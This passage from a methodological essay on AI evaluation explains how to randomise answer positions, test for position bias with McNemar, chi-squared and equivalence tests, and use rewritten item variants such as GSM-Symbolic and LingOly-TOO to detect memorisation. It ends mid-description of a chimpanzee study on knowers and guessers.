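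Independent draws are usually better for AI systems, because a language model can count and a tester can often run thousands of trials. Jadoul and colleagues themselves prefer more trials where possible and consider the constraints less important in long series.

With any design, the tester can test simple rules on the actual trial sequence before the experiment, such as always choosing A, repeating the last winner or alternating. *Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?* reports a related check. The researchers' constrained order had made successive trials weakly dependent, so they gave the same order to a simulated observer that ignored earlier trials. The analysis found no strategy in the observer's answers, so the order itself had not produced the strategies they saw in the animals.

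### What random placement leaves in the score

With random placement, the system that knows 60% of the answers in a four-option test and otherwise picks A averages 70%, the same as a system that knows 60% and guesses evenly. Randomising removes the advantage of position, but ten percentage points of the score still come from lucky guesses.

The tester can remove most of that credit by showing each item in all four rotations of its options and counting it as correct only if the system picks the right option every time. A system that guesses uniformly at random passes an item with probability (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%. The table compares the two ways of scoring.

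| System | One random order | Right in all four rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Knows 60%, otherwise picks A | 70% | 60% |
| Knows 60%, otherwise guesses evenly | 70% | 60.2% |
| Always picks A | 25% | 0% |
| Picks the longest option, which is right on 60% of items | 60% | 60% |
| Can solve every item but slips at random on 5% of trials | 95% | 81% |

The stricter score does not detect the system that uses length, and it lowers the result by 14 points for the system that can solve everything but sometimes makes mistakes. It measures reliability as well as knowledge, so it shouldn't replace the ordinary score.

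The guessing correction used in the partial-input tests turns a score of 70% back into 60% without any extra trials. But a system that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and the correction will credit it with some answers it did not know. Under the four-rotation rule, guessing between the remaining two options succeeds only 6% of the time.

### What the designs cost

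Suppose the tester has 100 items and the system again knows 60 and picks A on the rest. The third column shows how far the random placement of correct answers typically moves its score from 70% (one standard deviation).

| Design | Trials | Luck of placement | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draw for each item | 100 | 2.7 points | Uneven use of places in short tests |
| Counterbalancing, with each place right 25 times | 100 | 2.1 points | Late trials become predictable if the system learns the earlier answers |
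| Latin square, with four orders per item | 400 | 0 | Does not cover every arrangement |
| All 24 orders of each item | 2,400 | 0 | Cost |

Counterbalancing helps only a little here, because it balances the test as a whole and the tester can't know in advance which 40 items the system will guess on. The last two designs balance each item separately. Each repeat of an item should be sent in a separate request, without feedback, so that the system can't remember the answer from the first time it saw the item.

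A Latin square is a set of orders in which every option appears once in each position. The four rotations 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123 form one, but option 1 comes directly before option 2 in three of them. The orders 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132 avoid this with the same number of orders, because each option comes directly before every other option exactly once. Balanced sets can also be larger. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which tests models that grade answers by choosing from a list of scores, uses a set of orders in which each score appears exactly twice in each position.

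The number of trials needed grows with the number of options. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), a biology benchmark, moved the correct option through every position, which turned 2,710 questions into 9,010 trials per model. Testing every possible order of the options takes 120 trials per question with five options and 3,628,800 with ten.

Some answer options can't move freely. "All of the above" has to stay last, and "both A and B" needs new letters after every shuffle. Shuffling also puts numerical lists out of order, as it did on MMLU. The tester can rewrite such items or leave them out of the comparison.

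Researchers who collect several answers to each item can also average them or take a vote. *Hearing the Order* (2025) notes that averaging over reordered options consistently reduces position bias but requires extra computation. The result then describes the model together with the averaging or voting procedure. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested a method that combines a model's probabilities for an order and its reverse. The method made answers consistent for about a third of the questions where they had changed with the order, but some of those answers were consistently wrong.

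### Did the shuffle change the answers?

To compare two orders of the same items, a tester should look at the items whose result changed. McNemar's test uses the number that were right only in the first order, b, and the number that were right only in the second, c. If the order makes no overall difference, each of these items is equally likely to fall in either group. The test calculates the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as these items did.

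Ku tested eight reasoning models on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, whose questions have five options. The models answered 1,037 questions from ten past tests in the original order and in one shuffled order, which was the same for every model.

| Model | Original order | Shuffled | Right only in original | Right only when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 |
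| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 |

None of the differences is significant (p = 0.69 for the last model), but a non-significant result can mean that the test is too small. On Ku's other set of 77 newer questions, the 8B model rose from 53.2% to 64.9% after the shuffle, and even this change was not significant (p = 0.078).

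To argue that the order made no important difference, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Ku set a margin of 2 percentage points either way. The test succeeds if the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, which rules out a rise or fall of 2 points or more. The interval's standard error is close to √(b + c)/n, where n is the number of items. For GPT-5 this gives an interval of about −0.4 to 0.3 points, well inside the margin. For the 7B model it gives −2.0 to 3.6 points, so the data don't show whether the order made a difference.

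Both small models switched between right and wrong answers on 25–30% of the questions. Ku attributes the changes to randomness rather than position because the gains and losses were about equal. But a system that always chose A when it couldn't answer a question would also produce equal gains and losses. If the correct answers are spread evenly across positions, A is as likely to be correct before a random shuffle as after it.

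Two other results support Ku's reading better. The models did not choose some letters significantly more often than others, and when the 7B model answered each question five times, its five answers matched on only 35.3% of the questions. That much variation without any special change of order could explain many of the changes.

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*. Each model answered 1,700 difficult questions with the options in eight orders, and also answered them eight times in the original order. When they reversed the options, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 56 right answers and gained 62. The difference is not statistically significant (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.65), but 118 questions changed between right and wrong, and another 52 answers moved from one wrong option to another.

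Repeating the original order shows how much of this turnover in answers is noise. The clearest case is twelve models that imitate Jev, a commercial system that gives a probability for each option. Over eight repeats, they picked the same option every time on 91.9–100% of the questions. Over eight different orders, they failed at least once on 23.2–64.2% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Their accuracy varied by only about one or two points, so neither steady accuracy nor consistent answers across repeats is evidence that a model ignores order.

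Song and colleagues moved each option's identifier along with its text, so their result concerns position in the list. In most tests the first option is always called A, so a preference for the letter can't be distinguished from a preference for the position. To separate the two, a tester has to randomise letters and positions independently.

### Which places does the system choose?

If every option stands in every place equally often, a system that ignores position will choose the places equally often too. The chi-squared statistic measures the departure from this,

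χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E,

where O is the number of times the system chose a place and E is the number expected from an even spread. Because χ² grows with the number of answers N, researchers often add Cramér's V, which for K places is

V = √(χ² / (N(K − 1))).

V runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 when every answer is in the same place. In 400 answers, the system that can solve 60% of the items and otherwise picks A would choose A about 220 times and each of the other three places about 60 times. These counts give χ² = 192 and V = 0.4, which is the share of items on which it picked A by default.

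When the order of options is random, a model that ignores position should choose each position about equally often, even if the question has no correct answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomises the order of its policy options independently on every run and tests for an even spread across positions in 32 combinations of model and type of situation. With 32 independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 81%. The benchmark therefore uses Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p value with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31 and so on, and stops at the first p value above its threshold.

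One number can hide different behaviour. Ok and colleagues show that when every option stands in every place equally often, the unevenness of a model's choices is the product of two quantities,

unevenness = flip rate × positional skew.

Unevenness here is the standard deviation of the share of answers each position receives. The flip rate is the share of items on which the model's chosen option changes with the order. The skew is the same standard deviation, calculated only on those items. If the model chooses the same option in all four rotations, right or wrong, the item adds one answer to each position and so cannot make the totals uneven.

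The system that falls back on A flips on 40% of items with a skew of 0.433, for a product of 0.173. A system that flipped on 80% of items with half the skew would have the same product but be much less stable. You can see this difference only by looking at the flip rate and the skew separately.

### Why high scores hide bias

A system has to be wrong sometimes for position to matter. Ok and colleagues prove that with K options and average accuracy A over the rotations,

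flip rate ≤ K(1 − A),

because every item that flips produces at least one wrong answer. At 98% accuracy with four options, no more than 8% of items can flip. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell almost in step with rising accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.95), and the limit explained only part of this.

A chi-squared test needs many more items to detect a preference for A when the system knows more of the answers. For the system that knows 60%, about 23 items give an 80% chance of a significant result. A system that knows 98% and also always picks A when stuck has V = 0.02, and the test would need about 9,000 items.

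*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) found this limit in practice. Its tool, inspect_permute, runs every order of each question's answer options and reports χ² and V with confidence intervals. Across 24,000 requests to four models on five MMLU subjects, it could detect position bias only where accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Tamba argues that finding no signal above that range means the bias can't be measured there, not that the model is unbiased.

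The upper limit agrees with the calculation, but the lower one may not hold generally, because weak models can still show a large positional preference. The small reasoning models that Nowak and colleagues tested on GPQA scored close to chance, yet their accuracy varied by 10 to 12 points depending on the answer's position.

Ku's strongest models scored 97–99%, above Tamba's range. Shuffling the options barely lowered these models' LSAT scores, which is good evidence that the scores did not depend on option order. We can infer little from this about whether option order would affect the same models on a test that is difficult for them.

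Looking only at the wrong answers can recover some of the lost information. With random placement, an unbiased system's wrong answers should be spread evenly across the positions. If a system knows 98% of 1,000 items and makes 15 mistakes, all at A, its preference for A is obvious. A count of all its answers would probably miss that preference. Fifteen mistakes would be too few to reveal a mild preference, though.

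### Many answers to one item

Running 50 items in 24 orders produces 1,200 answers but still only 50 items. Someone who knows the capital of France will get that item right in every order, so the answers are not independent, and the usual formula makes accuracy look more certain than it is. If the correlation between answers to the same item is ρ and each item has m answers, the effective number of answers is

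N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the 1,200 answers are worth about 96.

A bootstrap that resamples whole items deals with this. The researcher draws 50 items at random from the 50, allowing repeats, keeps all 24 answers to each, calculates the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The range spanned by the middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval. Song and colleagues resample groups of questions from the same source, which also accounts for similarities between questions.

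In a session with memory, neighbouring answers may also depend on each other, so the researcher should resample whole sessions. *Previous training as a determinant of response dependency at the threshold* describes this dependence in people who judged the same brightness repeatedly and said "yes" more often after a "yes" than their overall rate predicted.

### Two methods that claim more

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, try to improve on random placement by tailoring it to each model. They first send thousands of null prompts, which ask the model to choose among meaningless options, and record how often it picks each place. If it picks place i with probability pᵢ, they put the right answer there with probability

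qᵢ = (1/pᵢ) / (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ),

so favoured places seldom hold the answer. The paper's theorem states that a model choosing by position alone will then be right with probability 1/n. The proof shows only that the probability is at most 1/n, with equality when the model has no preference. Uniform random placement already gives exactly 1/n for any preference.

SCOPE penalises a model's position preference, which it is supposed to cancel. Suppose a model picks A on 70% of null prompts and each of the other three positions on 10%. SCOPE then puts the right answer at A only 4.5% of the time, so the model's guesses succeed 12.7% of the time instead of 25%. If the model knows the answers to 60% of the items, it scores 65%, while an unbiased guesser with the same knowledge scores 70%.

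Jeong and colleagues also claim that any accuracy above 1/n must come from understanding. But if this model leaned towards B on real questions, it could score 31.8% by choosing B every time. SCOPE also tends to place the most similar wrong option far from the right one, so the arrangement depends on content and creates a new cue.

Jeong and colleagues' case against ordinary shuffling rests partly on one result for Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU. Its accuracy was 67.6% normally, 67.1% without option labels, 64.6% with shuffled options and 23.8% with both changes. They infer that the model could no longer use shortcuts. But a fall to chance would mean that the model knew nothing, and a fault in the answer format or the scoring seems more likely. SCOPE also removes the labels and moves the answers, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, still answered 398 of 500 common-sense questions correctly all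 five times.

Radha and Goktas (2025), in *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, use randomisation to estimate how much a model reasons. They vary the share of questions with randomised answer places, θ, from 0 to 1, and treat each answer as a mixture of reasoning, memorising and guessing. Reasoning always succeeds, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and memorising succeeds always in one favoured place and a quarter of the time elsewhere. With accuracy F in the favoured place and G in the others,

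memorising = (F − G)/0.75 and reasoning = (F − 0.25)/0.75 − memorising.

For the worked system, with F = 100% and G = 60%, the formulas give 53% memorising and 47% reasoning, but the system actually knows 60% of the answers and falls back on A for the other 40%. The formulas are wrong because they assume that a system that always picks A is right a quarter of the time when the answer is elsewhere, when in fact it is never right. The names "memorising" and "reasoning" are also misleading, because a model that has memorised the text of every right answer will find it in any position, and the formulas will count this as reasoning.

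Radha and Goktas tested GPT-4o mini, an older model, on GPQA without letting it write out its reasoning. They report that accuracy was highest with the answer at A (42.9%), lowest at D (23.5%), and converged on 25% at full randomisation. Shuffling the answers doesn't remove what the model knows, so accuracy should have settled at the average of the four positions, which must be at least (42.9 + 3 × 23.5)/4 ≈ 28%. The reported convergence must therefore have another cause, perhaps how they calculated accuracy as θ changed.

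### A recipe

For every trial, testers randomise the order of all the options, including the wrong ones, with each order equally likely. They randomise the option labels separately if the test should distinguish a bias toward certain letters from a bias toward certain positions. If the prompt contains worked examples, they choose the positions of those answers independently of the test item's. They also shuffle the premises where the logic allows it, vary where the problem appears in a long prompt, and draw any new numbers and names separately. To measure bias as well as cancel its average effect, they run a balanced set of orders on at least some of the items, and repeat one order the same number of times.

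The record of each trial should include the random seed, the exact order and labels shown, the raw answer, and the option it refers to. It should also include the item, session and trial numbers, any feedback the system received, and the model's version and settings.

The results should include overall accuracy, with an uncertainty interval that treats the item as the unit, and accuracy for each position of the right answer. They should also include the share of items the system got right in every rotation, and the flip rate alongside the rate at which answers changed when the order stayed the same. Wrong answers should be reported by number and position. For tests with feedback, the results should also include the scores that "always A", "repeat what won" and "alternate" would have earned on the sequence the system saw.

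## What happens when the same problem is rewritten with new values or names?

Shuffling the options can't stop a system from recognising an answer it has memorised. Testers can block this shortcut with item variants, which change an item's numbers, names or symbols but keep the same solution method. A system that can carry out the method should do about as well on the new version as on the old one, while a system that only remembers the old answer will fail.

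### Turning a problem into a template

A template is an item with blanks, plus a program that fills the blanks and works out the answer. The earlier item about a baker, who fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30, becomes a template in five steps:

1. Mark what can change: the person, the number of trays t, the rolls per tray r and the number sold s.
2. Give each variable a range, such as 5 to 15 trays, 4 to 12 rolls and 20 to 60 sold.
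3. State the constraints. Here the baker can't sell more rolls than the trays hold, so s ≤ t × r.
4. Write the answer as a formula, t × r − s.
5. Draw values at random, discard any draw that breaks a constraint, and fill in the text.

| Version | Trays | Rolls per tray | Sold | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 8 | 30 | 66 |
| First variant | 9 | 11 | 41 | 58 |
| Second variant | 14 | 7 | 52 | 46 |
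| Broken draw | 6 | 5 | 48 | −18 |

In the broken draw, someone sells 48 rolls out of 30. Without the constraint, the program would record −18 as the right answer and mark down a system that pointed out the mistake. About one in seven draws from these ranges produces an impossible problem.

Draws with few trays break the constraint most often, so discarding the draws that break it raises the average number of trays from 10 to 10.5. A template can therefore produce slightly larger numbers than its designer intended, which matters for a dispute described below.

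The methods in this table change progressively more of the item.

| What changes | What this blocks | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and names | Recalling the answer to a particular item | A practised recipe for that type of item, and cues in the unchanged wording |
| Symbols or spelling | Using knowledge tied to the familiar words | Practice on the same kind of puzzle |
| Rules | Habits that work only under the usual rules | Practice with the alternative rules |
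| The whole problem | Recalling an item or a fixed sequence of steps | Regularities in the program that writes the problems |

### New numbers and names

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They drew 50 variants from each template, giving 50 new test sets of 100 problems. A program checked that the original values met each template's constraints and produced the original answer. People reviewed ten variants of each template and any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

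The team tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples and requiring it to reason step by step. The table shows accuracy in per cent for seven of them. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many standard deviations the original score lies above the mean of the new sets.

| Model | Original 100 problems | Mean of 50 new sets | Standard deviation of the sets | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
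| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.56 | 3.3 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 2.99 | 2.6 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.82 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.38 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.87 | 0.1 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.94 | −0.2 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.58 | −0.9 |

Changing only the names left most models close to their original scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some test problems had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that the models of the time could not reason logically but imitated reasoning steps from their training.

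Earlier that year, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 competition problems in MATH as programs. They kept the programs private and planned to publish three new sets of variants every quarter, so that a model could not have trained on the latest ones.

One original problem asks for all solutions of √(3x + 6) = x + 2. The solutions are −2 and 1, but the benchmark's answer key lists only 1. Some models also gave only 1, but these matches with the faulty key disappeared on corrected variants. This suggests that the models had memorised the key, although a careless solver could also lose −2 by dividing both sides by x + 2.

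Srivastava and colleagues count a problem as solved only if the model gets the original and all three variants right. Their "reasoning gap" is the percentage by which this stricter score falls below the score on the originals. The gap ranged from 58.35% to 80.31% across the models they tested. They interpret a gap of zero as true reasoning and a gap of 100% as full memorisation.

But unreliable models would also show large gaps. If a model that has solved the original solves each variant independently with probability q, the gap is

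1 − q³.

If a model's success rate on each attempt, q, is 75%, the gap is 58%, and if q is 58%, the gap is 80%. A model that had memorized no answers and failed a quarter of its attempts would therefore have about the same gap as the best model in the study. Srivastava and colleagues also used simple prompts and expected smaller gaps if the models could reason step by step.

Some variants may be harder than the originals. In one problem, the model must find the probability that the two E's in SIXTEEN are not adjacent after the letters are randomly rearranged. For a word of n letters with two E's, the answer is (n − 2)/n, which is 5/7 for SIXTEEN. The program replaces SIXTEEN with a random string of 6 to 16 letters. GPT-4 solved the original and one of the three variants. Language models read text in pieces that often contain several letters, so GPT-4 may have known the method but miscounted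 the letters.

### Did the scores on GSM-Symbolic really fall?

Critics objected that the drops on GSM-Symbolic could be sampling error and that the new numbers could be harder. The first objection depends heavily on the choice of statistical test, as Gemma2-9b-it's drop of 7.9 points shows.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to check whether the mean of the 50 new scores differed from the original score of 87.0, which the test treats as exact. The standard error of the mean is 2.99/√50 ≈ 0.42 points, so the drop is about 19 standard errors. By this test, scores changed significantly for nearly all the models they examined.

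*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts critique by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov, treats the original score as a sample too. With only 100 problems, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points. Gemma2-9b-it's drop is then about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems, and one did significantly better.

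Two of those four results, Gemma-7b's apparent large drop and Llama3-8b's apparent large gain, may come from a mistake in the published scores. On the new sets, each model has exactly the same mean and standard deviation as its instruction-tuned version, even though the two versions' original scores differ by 17 points for Gemma and 13 for Llama. Someone may have copied one version's results into the other's row.

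The critique's test is also conservative, because the original and new sets share the same 100 templates. If these happen to be easy, both scores rise, so much of the sampling error cancels out when the scores are compared. The last column of the table shows more directly whether the original numbers look like just another draw from the templates. Gemma2-9b-it's original score is 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, which would happen by chance about once in 100 times. GPT-4o shows no sign of a drop.

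In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. A pupil who can solve every primary-school problem and no secondary-school problem will score 50% on an even mixture, and chance plays no part in that score. The researchers argue that a true reasoner should solve a renamed problem if and only if it solved the original, and Gemma2-9b did not meet this standard. Demanding consistency is reasonable, but a model can be inconsistent without its average score falling, so their reply doesn't establish that the new problems lowered the scores.

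Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a method that takes the shared templates into account. Their statistical model is

log-odds of a right answer = baseline + effect of being a variant + difficulty of the template.

They estimated its uncertainty by resampling whole templates, for the same reason that a tester should resample whole items. Eight of the 20 models changed significantly, whereas chance alone would produce about one, so the effect is real for some models. The other twelve could still have small drops that the test missed, because it used only 100 original problems.

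The second objection, about the size of the numbers, also has some support. The critique in ICLR Blogposts examines a template about a child's toys. The original problem has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500, so it can't reproduce the original. The critics tested Phi-3.5-mini on plain addition and estimated that the larger numbers would cut its chance of getting three sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%. They note that this is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. But the model scored 88% on the original problems, even with any reasoning errors counted against it, so its arithmetic in written solutions must be better than this estimate suggests.

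Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. For a solution with four equations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, much less than the actual drop of 7.9 points.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new problems generally contain larger numbers. When they controlled for number size, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Five of the eight also no longer showed the drop under any of the four alternative prompts, which used differently worded solutions or asked for a short program. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

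Larger numbers and sampling error thus account for much, but not all, of the reported decline. The rest is evidence that a few small models had learned something specific to GSM8K, but it falls far short of showing that language models can't reason.

### New symbols and spelling

A system can also avoid reasoning by using general knowledge, and changing the numbers in a problem doesn't prevent this. For example, problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students, give words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to infer the grammar and translate something new. A model that already knows the language can skip the inference. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LingOly-TOO* that GPT-5 can translate Welsh without the examples a puzzle would provide.

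Experts wrote rules for changing the spelling of the language in 82 problems. The rules set which letters could be exchanged in each problem, and a program used them to draw up to six new spellings. The grammar and the steps of the solution stayed the same. The original and respelled problems together contained 6,995 questions, and an answer had to match the right one exactly.

The exchange can't be arbitrary. The Turkish suffix meaning "without" is "-siz" after e or i, "-suz" after o or u, "-süz" after ö or ü, and "-sız" after a or ı. Speakers form the two vowels in each pair with similar lip shapes and tongue positions, which helps a solver see the pattern. A program can exchange whole pairs, such as e and i with o and u. If it exchanged only i and o, the groups would become e with o and i with u, which have no such similarity, and the puzzle would be much harder and perhaps impossible.

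The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems, but none scored above 0.48 on the respelled ones, where GPT-5 did best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 when it reasoned before answering and 0.30 when it didn't, so reasoning helped but didn't remove the gap between original and respelled problems.

Two further tests suggest that knowledge of the languages explains part of the gap. Khouja and colleagues removed the examples needed to solve the problems, leaving only the questions. GPT-4o still got 7% of the hard-to-guess questions right in the original spelling, in some cases by translating directly into Welsh, but only 1% in the new spellings. In the harder problems, respelling also lowered scores more for languages with more speakers.

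The researchers obtained five problems from the 2025 contest before it published them online. Respelling lowered scores on these by a similar amount, so memory of the problems themselves can't fully explain the drop.

Some of the fall may come from the strange spellings themselves, since people also do slightly worse on them. The researchers kept people's names and some borrowed words, which a model might use to recognise the language. A model that has practised on many linguistics puzzles can also still use that practice.

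The choice of new symbols matters in logic problems too. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) replaced the names of relations between people with random letters, so that one person's character trait became "ntoea". ChatGPT did better when the labels were plain codes such as "r1". Both labels hide the meaning equally, so the way the model processes unusual strings probably caused the extra errors with random letters. When Khouja and colleagues separated the letters in their puzzles to test for this problem, scores didn't improve, but their model had scored under 9% even on the original puzzles.

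### New rules

A system can follow a procedure it has practised often even when the symbols are new. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules the procedure depends on. Their 11 "counterfactual" tasks include arithmetic in unusual number bases, programming in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

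In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 35 = 62. In base 9, the same digits give 63, because seven plus five is twelve, which is one nine and three ones, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1. A system that adds in base 10 out of habit will answer 62, so this is a conflict item. But 21 + 32 is 53 in both bases because nothing carries, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the system followed the new rule.

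A model might fail because it hasn't understood the new rule. To check, Wu and colleagues added a much simpler question about each rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next, where the right answer after 18 is 20. If a model passes this check and still fails the sums, it has probably understood the rule but can't apply it reliably.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all old models now. On most tasks the models beat random guessing under the new rules, but they consistently did much worse than under the usual ones. The researchers concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that worked only in the usual conditions.

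The comparison is fair only if the new task is about as difficult as the old one, which is harder to ensure when changing rules than when changing numbers. The new rules also may not have been new to the models, since programmers use base 16 and some programming languages count from 1. Wu and colleagues say they did not try to find rules absent from the training data.

### Problems generated on demand

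Every template keeps the structure of one problem. A generator can vary the structure as well. It draws a set of quantities, decides at random which ones depend on which, chooses the operations, and then writes a sentence for each link. For example:

"The kiosk has 4 trays. The café has twice as many trays as the kiosk. The bakery has 3 more trays than the café. How many trays does the bakery have?"

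The program works out the answer, 11, by following the links. It can lengthen the chain, scramble the sentences or add quantities that the question doesn't need. A generator of this general kind produced iGSM, a mathematics dataset that Mirzadeh and colleagues describe as a forerunner of their work. Russin and colleagues also trained their networks on rankings from this kind of generator.

The number of possible structures grows quickly with the number of quantities in a problem. If there are n quantities and each one after the first depends on exactly one earlier quantity, there are (n − 1)! patterns of dependence. With three possible operations for each link, six quantities allow 5! × 3⁵ = 29,160 structures before the program has chosen any numbers or names. A system can't get far by memorising the steps for each structure.

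A system can still learn the generator's patterns. If every question is about the last quantity mentioned, the system never has to work out which quantity matters. Producing more items doesn't help if the generator puts the same cue into each of them, as RAVEN's did.

### Do current models still lose points?

By 2024, changing the numbers and names in school arithmetic problems no longer made much difference to the strongest models' scores. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points and o1-mini gained 1.5. But scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference, so these results are weak evidence about harder mathematics.

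In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that look relevant but shouldn't affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted those five kiwis. On problems with such clauses, GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1%, and even o1-preview's fell to 77.4%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original questions with added clauses were not public, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. At first, scores fell about as much as they had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 of 945 clauses it judged truly irrelevant. On these questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be chance.

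The difference must come from the questions, because GPT-4o's loss disappeared too, and it was the same version that had been available in 2024. The post instead presents the result as a sign that the 2024 findings no longer describe current models. The filter may have removed clauses that a sensible reader could take either way. Since a language model did the sorting, it may also have removed irrelevant clauses that language models tend to misread. When a second model sorted the clauses, it kept 36% instead of 12%, and the losses were still not significant. With 117 questions, though, a loss of 3 or 4 points could easily go unnoticed.

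Larger gaps remain when testers change the symbols. GPT-5 and the other reasoning models still lost points in LingOly-TOO, though the study predates GPT-5's successors. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) disguised logic and reasoning questions, for example by replacing the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with the names of planets and supplying the key. Two computer science students checked that the questions kept their meaning. Across four kinds of task, average performance fell by 41% to 49% relative to the original questions. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering. However, the solver has to decode the planets before starting on the original problem, so the fall doesn't show that the models had been relying on a shortcut.

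### Average, spread and consistency

Three systems can earn the same score on an original test but behave very differently on its variants. The table assumes 100 templates with ten variants each, grouped into ten new test sets.

| System | Original score | Mean of the variants | Standard deviation across sets | Templates solved in all ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can solve 80 templates and never slips | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% |
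| Has an 80% chance on every question | About 80% | 80% | 4 points | 11% |
| Can solve 60 templates and remembers 20 other original answers | 80% | 60% | 0 | 60% |

A system's mean score across the variants estimates how often it will solve a new problem of the same kind, so it is the right figure for someone who wants to use the system on such problems. If the variants are as hard as the original, a mean clearly below the original score is evidence that the system had an advantage on the original.

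The spread shows how much a score depends on which numbers the tester happened to draw. If a system solves a variant of template t with probability pₜ, the standard deviation across sets of N templates is

√(Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ)) / N.

Templates that the system always solves or never solves add nothing to this sum. For Gemma2-9b-it, the formula gives 4.1 points if every template has the same chance of success, and the observed spread was 3.0. The model was therefore more consistent than equal chances would predict, but it must have solved some templates with some numbers but not with others. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat this variation as a sign of fragile reasoning. Their critics reply that occasional arithmetic slips would also cause it. The spread alone isn't enough to show which explanation is right, but it is large enough that a difference of 2 or 3 points on one fixed set is a poor basis for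 ranking two models.

The share of items solved in every variant supports the strongest claim, that the system can apply the method reliably whatever the values. As with the four-rotation score, occasional slips also lower this share, and they lower it more as the number of variants grows. A system that is right 95% of the time will solve only 8% of items in all fifty variants, so the share means little unless the researcher states how many variants each item had.

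Khouja and colleagues use a related measure, the average score when only the lowest-scoring spelling of each problem is counted. GPT-5 scores 0.29 on this measure, compared with an overall average of 0.48. Some of that gap would appear even if spelling had no effect, because the lowest of several varying scores is always below their mean. To measure how much, a tester would have to give the model the same spelling of each problem several times and take the lowest of those scores.

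## Why change the procedure as well as the questions?

Changing the numbers, names and even rules in a test still leaves the system with the same kind of instructions, questions and answer format, and a shortcut can depend on any of these. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison, the newer models led on ARC only when it had lettered options. They would probably have kept that lead on a thousand new science questions in the same lettered format.

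If the procedure itself creates a connection with the right answer that holds on every trial, randomising can't remove it. To expose a rule that relies on that connection, the tester needs a second procedure in which the rule fails. Psychologists argued for a long time about this problem in research on chimpanzees.

### The adviser who saw

In *Inferences about guessing and knowing by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Povinelli, Nelson and Boysen (1990) tested whether chimpanzees understand that someone who has seen where food is hidden knows where it is. Each chimpanzee had two human advisers. One, the Guesser, left the room. The other, the Knower, put food in one of four containers behind a screen, so the chimpanzee could see who was hiding the food but not where. When the Guesser came back, the Knower pointed at the container with the food, and the Guesser pointed at one of the other three,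 chosen at random. The chimpanzee could search one container and keep any food it found.

A chimpanzee that picked containers at random would find the food 25% of the time, and one that followed a randomly chosen adviser would find it 50% of the time. A score of 50% therefore shows only that the animal has learned to go where people point.

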